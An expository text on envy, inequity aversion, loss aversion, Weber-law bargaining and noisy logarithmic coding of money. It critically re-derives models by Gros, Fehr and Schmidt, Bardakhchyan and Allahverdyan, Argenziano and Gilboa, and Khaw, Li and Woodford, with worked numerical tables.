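People may compare themselves with particular others rather than with an average. In an appendix to his 2022 paper, Gros considers an agent that compares its income I with every other agent's income and averages the log ratios. He shows that this agrees with his original envy term in the linear approximation. The exact result is just as simple:

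(1/M) · Σ ln(I/Iⱼ) = ln I − (1/M) · Σ ln Iⱼ = ln(I/G),

where G is the geometric mean of all incomes, the M-th root of their product. The reference level changes from the ordinary average Ī to G, so the two measures differ by

ln(I/G) − ln(I/Ī) = ln(Ī/G).

This difference is the same for everyone. Economists call it the mean log deviation and use it to measure inequality. It is zero if all incomes are equal and positive otherwise.

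Take five people with incomes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The average is 2, but the geometric mean is only 1.43:

| Income | Relative deviation from the average | Log ratio to the average | Average of pairwise log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (four people) | −0.50 | −0.693 | −0.358 |
| 6 (one person) | +2.00 | +1.099 | +1.433 |
| Sum over all five | 0 | −1.674 | 0 |

The mean log deviation is 0.335. Pairwise comparison nearly halves the dissatisfaction of the poor, because each of them compares with three equals and only one rich person. It also makes satisfaction and dissatisfaction sum to zero across the group, since every log ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. When people compare themselves with the average instead, inequality makes the group dissatisfied overall. Whether envy lowers welfare in the model therefore depends on which comparison the modeller uses.

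When incomes differ only slightly, it hardly matters whether people compare themselves with the average or with each other pairwise. If four people earned 1.9 and a fifth earned 2.4, the average would still be 2 and the mean log deviation would be only 0.005. In Gros's (2020) two-class society, the mean log deviation is 0.14. If those agents compared their rewards pairwise and kept the same strategies, the lower class's log ratio would change from −0.375 to −0.237.

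### The ultimatum game and the strength of envy

Gros used the ultimatum game, in which two players divide a sum of money, to find out how strong envy is in real people. The proposer offers the responder a share s and keeps 1 − s. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. Responders who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

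Real proposers are much more generous. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) pooled 875 offers from earlier experiments and found that 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum and only 3.8% were below 20%. Almost nobody offered more than half. In a later meta-analysis of 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

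Gros sets the sum to 1, so that the average payoff is ½. A responder who accepts has a reward of

R(s) = s + ε · ln(s/½),

and rejects the offer if this is negative. Gros takes 0.4 to be the lowest offer that responders accept. Setting R(0.4) to zero gives ε = 0.4/ln(1.25) = 1.79, which he puts at about 1.75. With the linear form the condition is s + ε(2s − 1) = 0, and ε is 2.0. The two estimates are close because an offer of 0.4 is only 20% below the average. For lower offers they differ more:

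| Lowest acceptable offer | ε with the logarithm | ε with the linear form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 4.27 | 4.50 |

The table also shows that the assumed lowest acceptable offer matters far more than the choice between the two forms. Gros's figure of 0.4 is what proposers usually offer, not the least that responders will accept. Proposers may offer more than this minimum because they don't know the responder's limit or because they want to be fair. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders reject offers of 20% or less, which puts the typical limit above 20% but does not suggest that it is as high as 40%.

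### Fehr and Schmidt's model of fairness

Fehr and Schmidt's own model makes it possible to estimate the limit. With two players, the utility of a player who gets x while the other gets y is

U = x − α · (y − x) if y is larger, and U = x − β · (x − y) if x is larger.

The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much he dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. With more than two players, each player compares his payoff with every other player's separately and averages the results.

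In the ultimatum game, a responder offered less than half has a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). This is exactly Gros's linear form with α in place of ε. The responder accepts if s is above

α/(1 + 2α).

To match earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. The lowest offers these groups would accept are then 0, 25%, 33% and 44%, so only one responder in ten would reject 40%. A selfish proposer who knew these proportions would do best to offer just over a third and keep almost two-thirds. The offer would have a 90% chance of being accepted, and most responders would have accepted less.

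Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of the two numbers from 40 articles. They found a mean α of 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. A responder with the mean α accepts any offer above 24%. In Gros's logarithmic formula, that limit corresponds to an ε of about 0.33, less than a fifth of his estimate.

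The correction affects Gros's conclusion about real societies. He multiplied his 1.75 by 3, because basic utilities in the 2022 model span a range of 3, and got an ε of about 5.25. Classes form in that model once ε reaches 1.5 to 2.5, so he thought human societies might be in the class-separated state. Multiplying 0.33 by 3 instead gives an ε of 1.0, and the linear estimate of 0.467 gives 1.4, both below the transition.

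Either way, the conversion is fragile, because the log ratio has no units but the money term beside it does. If the sum to be divided is five times as large and ε stays at 1.79, the responder should accept anything above 25% instead of 40%, because the money term grows but the envy term does not. The linear envy term has the same flaw, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not, because it measures inequality in money and all its terms grow together. In an Indonesian experiment they cite, raising the sum from 40,000 to 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for the participants, reduced the proportion of offers between 40% and 50% only from 66% to 57%. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that larger sums lead to lower offers and fewer rejections. Offers are only indirect evidence about what responders accept, but the modest change in the Indonesian experiment does not support a drop as large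 as the one from 40% to 25%.

Bargaining between two people may also not reveal how envy works in a competitive society. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which nine proposers made competing offers to one responder, who could accept only the best. In all four countries where it was run, the responder was getting almost the whole sum within five or six rounds. Their model predicts this outcome for any values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent the inequality, so even one who hates it will try to make the winning offer. A strong dislike of inequality may therefore have no effect on what people do in a market.

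### A kink at the reference level

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function has a kink at equality. For a responder with Nunnari and Pozzi's mean parameter values, including β = 0.331, utility increases by 1.93 for each unit of money as the offer rises towards half. Beyond half, it increases by only 0.34 per unit, because each further unit adds to an inequality that the responder dislikes. Gros's function is smooth at this point, with a slope of 1 + 2ε on both sides of an equal split.

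The two models also differ in how people feel about being ahead, which Gros's agents enjoy. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, his linear envy term has α = ε and β = −ε. Fehr and Schmidt thought people with a negative β exist, but excluded them because they make almost no difference to the outcomes of the experiments. In Nunnari and Pozzi's data, β was zero or negative in only 21 of 144 estimates. This counts against the upper half of Gros's envy term, at least for strangers dividing money in a laboratory. The lower half also has problems, since α was zero or negative in 57 of 145 estimates.

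Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α, the weight people put on being behind, is at least as large as β, the weight they put on being ahead. They compared this to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Later evidence does not support the assumption. Being behind mattered more than being ahead in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates.

Loss aversion itself comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Its value function applies to a gain or loss z, measured in money from the reference level:

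v(z) = zᵃ for gains, and v(z) = −λ · (−z)ᵃ for losses.

The exponent a is usually below 1, so each further gain adds less value. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's median estimate of λ in 1992 was 2.25, which *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) still uses for comparison. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955.

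The logarithm also gives losses more weight than equal gains, but how much more depends on their size:

| Gain or loss as a share of the reference level | Weight of the loss ÷ weight of the gain, with the logarithm | The same, in prospect theory with λ = 1.955 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 3.59 | 1.96 |

The two agree at about 60%. For small changes, the logarithm is nearly straight and implies almost no loss aversion. The linear approximation implies none for changes of any size.

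Below the reference level, the curves also bend in opposite directions. Suppose that someone's usual pay is 2,000 euros and it falls in three steps of 500:

| Fall in pay | Log ratio lost | Relative deviation lost | Prospect theory with a = 0.9, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 1,500 | 0.288 | 0.25 | 0.287 |
| 1,500 to 1,000 | 0.405 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| 1,000 to 500 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.236 |

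On the log scale, each successive cut of the same size hurts more than the last, while in prospect theory it hurts less. The linear approximation lies between the two because every cut hurts the same amount. It therefore understates large losses only if the logarithm is the right standard. Compared with prospect theory, it overstates how much each further cut adds.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, analysed 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers and found that, on average, people become less sensitive to further gains and losses. However, according to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), 24% of the meta-analysis's estimates for losses have an exponent of 1 or more. An exponent above 1 makes each further loss hurt more, as the logarithm does. The experiments mostly involve gambles for modest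 sums, so they may be a poor guide to how people feel about losing three-quarters of their pay.

Researchers also dispute whether the kink exists. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) lists two meta-analyses that found much lower values of λ than Brown and colleagues did. One found 1.31 across 17 studies. The other reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and found 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated an experiment that had seemed to show loss aversion even for small losses. They reproduced the result with the original design but attributed it to features that treated losses differently from gains, such as listing the losses in increasing order.

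Small losses are the decisive test for a kink, because a smooth curve predicts no loss aversion close to the reference level. If Zeif and Yechiam are right, the logarithm's smoothness at the average is not a defect. In three representative surveys with 3,000 Americans in total, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found that about half the participants were willing to accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly with students or other laboratory participants, had classified 70% to 90% of people as loss-averse. An average λ of about 2 may therefore describe the usual participants in experiments better than it describes the population.

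## Bargaining by noticeable differences

Bernoulli and Gros both start from a logarithm. In 2024 V. G. Bardakhchyan and A. E. Allahverdyan proposed a theory of two-player bargaining that starts from Weber's law alone, without assuming that sensation follows any particular curve. Each player ignores changes in utility smaller than a fixed fraction of a baseline. When these fractions are small, the players reach an outcome that John Nash derived in 1950 from quite different assumptions.

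### The bargaining problem

Two people can gain by cooperating, but they have to agree on how. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of utilities, and the disagreement point is the pair they get if the talks fail. The Pareto line consists of the agreements where neither person can do better without the other doing worse. If Bill and Jack are dividing 100 euros and care only about money, the disagreement point is zero for each, and every division of the full 100 euros is on the Pareto line.

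A person's choices do not fix the unit or the starting point of utility. If a function u describes someone's choices, so does a·u + b for any b and any positive a. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, therefore set the utility of disagreement to zero and left the units open. He then required three things of a solution:

- No other available agreement is better for both players.
- Players in symmetrical positions get equal utilities.
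- Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen anyway does not change the outcome.

Only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies all three. It is the agreement with the largest product of the two utilities.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Jack added his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product would be only 42. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same swap still has the largest product.

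### How Weber's law narrows the range

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan keep Nash's first condition and drop the third. In their theory, a player with baseline utility u and Weber fraction w (they call it a Weber constant) accepts anything between (1 − w)·u and u, because changes smaller than w·u are irrelevant to him. To fix the baselines, they assume that the two players' acceptable ranges cover the same stretch of the Pareto line. Bill's best agreement in that range is then the worst Jack will accept, and vice versa. The same range results when the players take turns making proposals and each uses the other's last proposal as his baseline.

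Suppose that Bill's Weber fraction is 10% and Jack's is 20%. If b is the most that Bill can get within the range and j the most that Jack can get, then

100 − j = 0.9b and 100 − b = 0.8j.

The solution is b = 71.43 and j = 35.71 euros. Weber's law narrows Bill's possible share from between 0 and 100 euros to between 64.29 and 71.43 euros.

If each player demands his best amount, the demands add up to 107.14 euros. As a compromise, each takes what the other proposed for him, 64.29 euros for Bill and 28.57 for Jack. They divide the remaining 7.14 euros in the same way, with 4.59 going to Bill and 2.04 to Jack. The remainder shrinks to 0.51 euros, then to a few cents, and the totals approach 69.23 euros for Bill and 30.77 for Jack.

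Jack gets less because he gives way more easily. Impatience would have the same effect. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, delay reduces the value of a deal by a fixed fraction per round, and the first proposer's share is

w_J/(w_B + w_J − w_B·w_J),

where w_B and w_J are the two players' fractions. This is also the formula for Bill's best share here, so an observed division of money cannot show whether the loser was insensitive or in a hurry.

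### When the result becomes Nash's

With small Weber fractions the acceptable range is short, and it hardly matters where in the range the players settle. Moving from Bill's end to Jack's costs Bill a fraction w_B of his utility and raises Jack's by a fraction of about w_J. Now consider the quantity

(1/w_B) · ln u_B + (1/w_J) · ln u_J.

A small relative change in u changes ln u by the same amount, so the move lowers the first term by about 1 and raises the second by about 1. The sum stays the same, which on a Pareto line of the usual shape happens only around its maximum. Maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product

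u_B^(1/w_B) · u_J^(1/w_J).

Game theorists call the result the asymmetric Nash solution. Its exponents are the players' bargaining weights, and here each player's weight is the inverse of that player's Weber fraction. A player who can notice changes half as large as the other can has twice the weight. If the two fractions are equal, the weights are equal too, and the result is Nash's original solution.

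In the 100-euro example, the weights are always 2 to 1 if Jack's fraction is twice Bill's, and the asymmetric Nash solution gives Bill 66.67 euros:

| Weber fractions (Bill, Jack) | Acceptable range for Bill | Bill's total after repeated division |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 64.29 to 71.43 | 69.23 |
| 1%, 2% | 66.44 to 67.11 | 66.89 |
| 0.1%, 0.2% | 66.64 to 66.71 | 66.69 |

When the fractions are large and the players' utility functions have different curvatures, the repeated procedure can miss the Nash solution even if the players' fractions are equal.

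The logarithm comes from adding up relative changes, as in the textbook version of Fechner's derivation, although no player in the theory perceives anything logarithmically. A noticeable step multiplies a player's utility by about 1 + w, so ln u divided by w roughly counts noticeable steps, and the asymmetric Nash solution maximises the players' total count. If Bill's fraction is 1% and Jack's is 2%, moving one euro from Jack to Bill at the solution gives Bill 1.5% more and takes 3% from Jack, which is 1.5 steps for each. The logarithm applies to what a player gains over the disagreement point, whereas Gros's applies to the ratio of a reward to the average.

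### Predictions for the ultimatum game

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan extend the theory to the ultimatum game, in which only one player makes a proposal. There is no counteroffer to compromise with, so the proposer takes the best end of the acceptable range. They use logarithmic utility, ln(1 + x/γ), where x is the money a player gets from the game and γ the money the player had before. If the players are identical, the condition is simple: the utility of the offer equals 1 − w times the utility of what the proposer keeps. Their calculations imply these offers:

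| Weber fraction | Previous money of each player | Sum to divide | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 48.8% |
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 49.7% |
| 10% | 5 | 1,000 | 38.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 43.1% |

The predicted offer between identical players is always below half, and it is closer to half if the players are richer or the sum is smaller. Real offers average about 40%, within the table's range. This is a weak test, however, because nobody has measured the Weber fractions, and almost any offer below half can be fitted by adjusting them.

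The assumed wealth is also unrealistic for a laboratory experiment. In three of the four rows, the players divide 20 or 200 times as much money as they already have. Participants in experiments usually divide a sum that is small compared with what they own, so the utility curve is almost straight over that range. The offer is then (1 − w)/(2 − w), or 47.4% for a Weber fraction of 10%. An offer of 40% would require a Weber fraction of one third.

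The same adjustment removes most of the predicted effect of larger stakes. For someone who owns 5,000 euros, raising the sum to be divided from 10 to 100 euros lowers the predicted offer by about a hundredth of a percentage point. That would agree with an experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, which found no significant difference in offers between stakes of 10 and 100 dollars. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan cite this experiment, among others, as evidence that people divide smaller sums more fairly, but it doesn't support that claim.

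They also cite *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011), which used much larger sums than earlier studies. Its main result was that responders become less likely to reject a given percentage as the stakes rise. This fits the theory better, since the predicted offer is also the least that the responder will accept. The evidence on offers is mixed. Oosterbeek and colleagues found lower offers at higher stakes, but Larney, Rotella and Barclay, in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, describe conflicting results and many studies too small to detect an effect.

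The theory makes bolder predictions when the players' Weber fractions differ. Suppose that each player starts with 5 and they divide 1,000. If the proposer's Weber fraction is 10% and the responder's is 1%, the proposer keeps only 151 and offers 849. With the fractions reversed, the proposer keeps 894. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan know of no experiment that has systematically tested such differences.

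The offers that Fehr and Schmidt collected are still a problem for the theory, because almost none exceeded half. With a nearly straight utility curve, a proposer facing a responder whose Weber fraction is 10% should offer more than half once the proposer's own fraction exceeds 11.1%. If people's fractions vary even moderately, offers above half should be common. The theory can avoid this prediction only if nearly everyone has the same fraction, or if proposers have a separate reason not to offer more than half.

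### Noticeable differences as a unit of utility

*Psychophysical foundations of the Cobb–Douglas utility function* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2017) applies Weber's law to quantities of goods instead of utilities. It builds on an example by R. Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference that one grain of sugar makes to a cup of coffee, so a drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1 for every n. Yet the drinker is not indifferent between no sugar and several spoonfuls. The number of noticeable steps between two cups therefore gives some indication of how strongly the drinker prefers one to the other. Ordinary consumer theory leaves out this strength of preference.

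Suppose that a consumer notices an increase in good i only if it multiplies the quantity xᵢ by more than cᵢ. On a logarithmic scale the threshold is then a constant, tᵢ = ln cᵢ. Argenziano and Gilboa add one assumption, separability: how well the consumer notices changes in one good does not depend on how much of the others he has. It follows that the utility of a bundle is

u = (1/t₁) · ln x₁ + (1/t₂) · ln x₂ + …

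Strictly, the result covers only bundles separated by a whole number of noticeable steps. The formula is the logarithm of the Cobb–Douglas utility function, a standard function under which a consumer spends a fixed share of income on each good.

Taken literally, the model makes spending depend on how small a change in quantity people can notice. Someone who can just notice a 5% change in the amount of bread and a 10% change in the amount of wine has weights of 20.5 and 10.5, and should spend 66% of the combined budget on bread. It is hard to believe that people spend the most on the goods whose amounts they can judge most finely by eye. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that separability is also doubtful for goods that people use together.

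*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses noticeable steps to compare utilities between people. Under its central axiom, when two allocations differ only in what one person receives, society should prefer the one that person noticeably prefers. If the person cannot tell them apart, society should treat the two as too close to matter. The axiom implies that society should add up individual utilities, each divided by that person's threshold, so that one noticeable step counts equally for everyone. Francis Edgeworth had proposed this equal weighting in 1881.

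The rule explains some common moral judgements. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space and a healthy driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. But the rule also gives the better of two bottles of wine to the connoisseur, who may have learned to appreciate it only because they were rich. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the layperson can learn too. In a two-period model, giving the layperson some good wine now creates more noticeable steps later. That reply doesn't apply to someone who will never be able to taste the difference.

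In both theories, a person's weight is the inverse of a threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa use the weights to say whose gain should count for more. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan use them to describe who gets more when both players pursue their own interests, and regard it as an advantage that they never compare one person's utility with another's.

The thresholds also differ. Argenziano and Gilboa define a noticeable step as a fixed amount of utility, while Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan define it as a fixed fraction of utility. In the ultimatum game, the second definition applies Weber's law to a utility that is already logarithmic, so the noticeable fraction of money is not constant. For a player who starts with 5, a 1% change in utility is a 1.6% change in money at a gain of 10, but a 4.6% change at a gain of 512.

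### Where utility starts

Weber could express a change as a fraction of a weight because weight has a natural zero, which utility lacks. Adding 90 to every value on a utility scale leaves the choices it describes unchanged, but turns a rise from 10 to 11, an increase of 10%, into a rise from 100 to 101, an increase of 1%. Argenziano and Gilboa instead count steps of fixed size, which does not require a zero.

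Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan's answer is Nash's: they count utility from the disagreement point. If d is the utility of disagreement, the relative change is

Δu/(u − d).

Adding a constant to the scale changes u and d equally and does not change the ratio, and changing the unit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. This solves the mathematical problem, but it also adds the psychological hypothesis that people judge concessions against what they would have if the talks failed. Suppose that Bill would receive 40 of the 100 euros without an agreement, and that his Weber fraction is small and equal to Jack's. Bill gets 70 euros if both count from the disagreement point and 50 if they count from zero.

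In experiments, bargainers make less use of a good fallback than this predicts. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) calls this a recurring puzzle. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, gave pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they could sell for real money. Pairs most often agreed to divide the money equally. In five of the twelve situations, equal division left one player with less than he would have got without a deal, yet a significant fraction of pairs still chose it. They rarely did so when it cost that player 62% or more of his fallback.

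The same experiment tested whether units matter. If one farmer's hens lay twice as many eggs, every product of gains doubles, so Nash's rule gives the same division of hens. But the participants changed the division, apparently to equalise earnings, and Nash's solution predicted their agreements poorly.

In a later experiment, reported in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg (2025) varied what the bargainers knew about each other. In general, shifting the anchoring points of the utility scale did not affect the outcome, but changing its units did. When the relevant information was private, neither change affected it. Bargainers who can't see each other's payoffs have no way to equalise them, so a theory without comparisons between people has the best chance of working in this case.

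None of these experiments measured a Weber fraction for utility. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan call the lack of direct tests the main open problem. They add that the fraction probably depends on a person's wealth, which they leave out of their calculations.

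## Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble

In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) wanted to explain why people turn down small bets that favour them. They repeatedly offered people a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and used the inconsistencies in the answers to infer how precisely each person perceived the amounts. This gave them something close to a Weber fraction for money, though not for utility. In their theory, the imprecision that makes people's answers inconsistent also causes risk aversion, which means preferring a sure sum to a gamble with an equal or higher expected value.

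### Why small bets are a puzzle

Many people would refuse a coin toss that costs them $100 if they lose and pays $110 if they win. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility of wealth does not explain this. Someone with wealth w and logarithmic utility accepts the bet if

(w + 110)(w − 100) > w²,

which is true for anyone with more than $1,100.

In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin (2000) showed that no other utility function of wealth solves the problem. Suppose that a woman would refuse a coin toss to lose $10 or gain $11 at any level of wealth, and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Gaining $11 must then add no more utility than losing $10 would take away, so each dollar gained is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. She would also refuse the bet if she were $11 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at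 least another eleventh with every further $11. The 220th extra dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much to her as a dollar she already has, and the 880th at most 1/2,000. With logarithmic utility and a wealth of $50,000, an extra $880 would lower the value of a dollar by less than 2%.

Adding up everything she could ever win gives

11 · [10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …] = 110.

An unlimited fortune would thus add no more utility than her last $110 already provides, and she would refuse to stake $110 on a coin toss for any prize at all. Rabin's exact calculation lowers the figure to $100. The same reasoning applies to other bets:

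| A person who always refuses a coin toss to | must also refuse a coin toss to |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

The refusals on the left are common, but hardly anyone would refuse the bets on the right.

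Rabin's argument also applies to people who refuse the small bet only at some levels of wealth. In one of his examples, a person refuses a coin toss to lose $100 or gain $105 only while her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. With $340,000, she would still have to refuse a coin toss to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

Rabin's explanation was loss aversion, as in prospect theory. Khaw and colleagues reply that this leaves open why the mind should care about gains and losses when what money can buy depends on total wealth. Loss aversion also does not explain why people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice.

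### How noise produces risk aversion

Khaw and colleagues apply the logarithmic number scale with constant random error to money, a hypothesis called noisy logarithmic coding. A person can take a sum C for certain, or a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The mind represents the two amounts by two random readings,

r_X ~ N(ln X, ν²) and r_C ~ N(ln C, ν²),

where N(m, ν²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation ν. The same amount therefore gives a slightly different reading each time. A value of 0.07 for ν corresponds to a Weber fraction of about 7% if the standard is 75% right answers.

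Since the readings are unreliable, the person combines them with what she expects. Suppose that the amounts in such choices usually have logarithms distributed as N(μ, σ²). By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of ln X is then a weighted average of the reading and the usual value,

β · r_X + (1 − β) · μ, with β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

The weight β is 1 if there is no noise and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. Converted back from logarithms, the expected amount is e^(α + β·r_X) for the gamble's prize and e^(α + β·r_C) for the sure sum, where α is the same constant in both.

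The person then picks whichever option has the higher expected value in money, so she takes the gamble if

p · e^(α + β·r_X) > e^(α + β·r_C).

The constant α cancels. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

r_X − r_C > (1/β) · ln(1/p).

The difference between the readings varies around ln(X/C) with a standard deviation of √2 · ν. The probability of taking the gamble is therefore

Φ{ [ln(X/C) − (1/β) · ln(1/p)] / (√2 · ν) },

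where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one half when the expression in square brackets is zero, which happens at

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

A person who perceived the amounts perfectly would be indifferent at X/C = 1/p, where the gamble's expected value equals the sure sum. Because 1/β equals 1 + ν²/σ², any noise raises the required ratio above 1/p.

Noise makes people favor the sure sum because their cautious estimates of the amounts lie closer together than the true amounts. With a β of 0.93, a prize twice the sure sum seems only about 1.9 times as large, so a 50% chance of winning it seems worth less than the sure sum.

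Khaw and colleagues illustrate this with a participant in an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee in 1951, who could repeatedly pay 5 cents for a half chance of a prize. Values of 0.07 for ν and 0.26 for σ fit the answers well. They make 1/β equal to 1.072, so the prize at which the participant accepts half the time is

5 · 2^1.072 = 10.5 cents,

close to the 10.7 cents that Khaw and colleagues report. With the same values, the participant would accept a fair prize of 10 cents 31% of the time and a prize of 12 cents 91% of the time.

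The utility of money is a straight line throughout this derivation. Khaw and colleagues accept that an extra dollar matters less to the rich but, like Bernoulli, treat utility as practically straight over a few dollars. A person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility who could have $10 for certain would want a 58% chance of $17.24 instead, plus about a tenth of a cent. Noise can demand much more than that. The table assumes a σ of 0.35:

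| Noise (ν) | Prize that makes a 58% gamble as attractive as a sure $10 | Probability of choosing a 58% chance of $25 over a sure $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $17.24 | 100% |
| 0.07 | $17.62 | nearly 100% |
| 0.20 | $20.60 | 75% |
| 0.35 | $29.73 | 36% |

The formula depends only on the ratio X/C, so people demand the same percentage premium for bearing risk whether the sure sum is ten cents or ten dollars. This answers Rabin's objection, because caution about small bets no longer implies absurd caution about large ones.

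The theory also covers losses. If C is a sure loss and X a larger, possible one, the same shrinkage makes X seem smaller than it is, so people should prefer to gamble. This would explain a result of Kahneman and Tversky's. They asked one group to imagine receiving a sum of money and then choosing between a sure gain and a gamble. Another group imagined receiving twice as much and then choosing between a sure loss and a gamble. The final outcomes were identical, but most people chose the sure gain in the first version and the gamble in the second. According to the theory, both groups want to end up with as much money as possible, but they choose differently because they have to estimate each amount as presented, before adding anything up.

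### Can people misperceive a printed number?

Khaw and colleagues rely on Dehaene's theory that the brain stores numbers in several forms at once, including an exact one for arithmetic and an approximate one for judging size. A person may therefore repeat the amounts perfectly and still use the approximate form to decide whether a 58% chance of $31.40 is better than a sure $15.70.

In a 2002 study, Dehaene and Marques asked people to estimate the prices of products. The spread of the answers grew in proportion to the average estimate, as it does when people guess the number of dots on a screen, even though the participants had learned the prices from printed or spoken numbers.

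The experiment at Columbia University used awkward numbers to discourage students from choosing by arithmetic. Each of the 20 students made several hundred choices between a sure sum and a 58% chance of a larger one. The sure sums were $5.55, $7.85, $11.10, $15.70, $22.20 and $31.40, each about 1.41 times the one before. The gamble's prize was between one and four times the sure sum. Every combination came up several times in random order, so the researchers could see how often a student took a given gamble.

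### Do choices depend only on the ratio?

The theory predicts scale invariance, meaning that multiplying both amounts by the same number does not change how often people take the gamble. When Khaw and colleagues plotted the share of gambles accepted against the ratio X/C, the curves for the six sure sums nearly coincided. The curve for $31.40 was somewhat flatter, perhaps because the students did not expect prizes above $50 and underestimated them.

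To test the prediction formally, they compared a single curve for all sure sums with a separate curve for each. They fitted both models to three quarters of the choices, used them to predict the rest, and penalised the model with more adjustable constants. With all students pooled, the data favoured the single curve by a factor of more than 400,000. With separate constants for each student, the factor was above 10⁶⁷⁴. Nearly all of this second figure comes from how badly the separate curves predicted the remaining choices, a common problem for models with so many constants. When students were considered individually, the data favoured the single curve for 19 of the 20.

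Scale invariance may not extend to larger sums. Holt and Laury (2002) found that people became more risk-averse when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, but not when the stakes were hypothetical. This finding is compatible with Khaw and colleagues' account, because the curvature of utility starts to matter at such sums.

They also compared their theory with models in which people have a curved utility for money won and a random error is added to each option's utility. The data favoured noisy coding over the best of these models by a factor of more than 10²⁶. This is weaker evidence for misperception than that factor suggests, because the rival models add an error of the same size whether the stakes are small or large. If the utility of winning X is instead X^β and the error grows in proportion to the utility, a person takes the gamble when p · X^β exceeds C^β, give or take a proportional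 error. This gives the same formula for choices as noisy coding. The comparison therefore supports an error that depends on ratios, but it cannot show whether the error arises when people perceive the amounts or when they value them.

The two explanations differ in how they relate risk aversion to inconsistency. With curved utility, a very consistent person can be very risk-averse. In the noise theory, people with noisier perception should be both less consistent and more risk-averse, provided that they expect similar amounts. Khaw and colleagues found this pattern among the 19 students whose choices were roughly scale-invariant. But they estimated both traits from the same choices, so testing the theory also required a separate measure of how precisely people perceive numbers.

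### Measuring the noise separately

Barretto-García and colleagues (2023), in *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations*, scanned the brains of 64 people while they judged which of two clouds of coins contained more. Outside the scanner, the same people chose between sure sums and gambles with a 55% chance of winning, with the amounts shown either as clouds of coins or as numerals.

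People who compared coin clouds less precisely were more risk-averse. The correlation was 0.35 when the gambles used clouds and 0.28 when they used numerals. People were also more risk-averse with clouds, which are harder to read than numerals. The theory predicts this if the clouds add noise. A theory that attributes risk aversion only to how much people value money predicts neither result.

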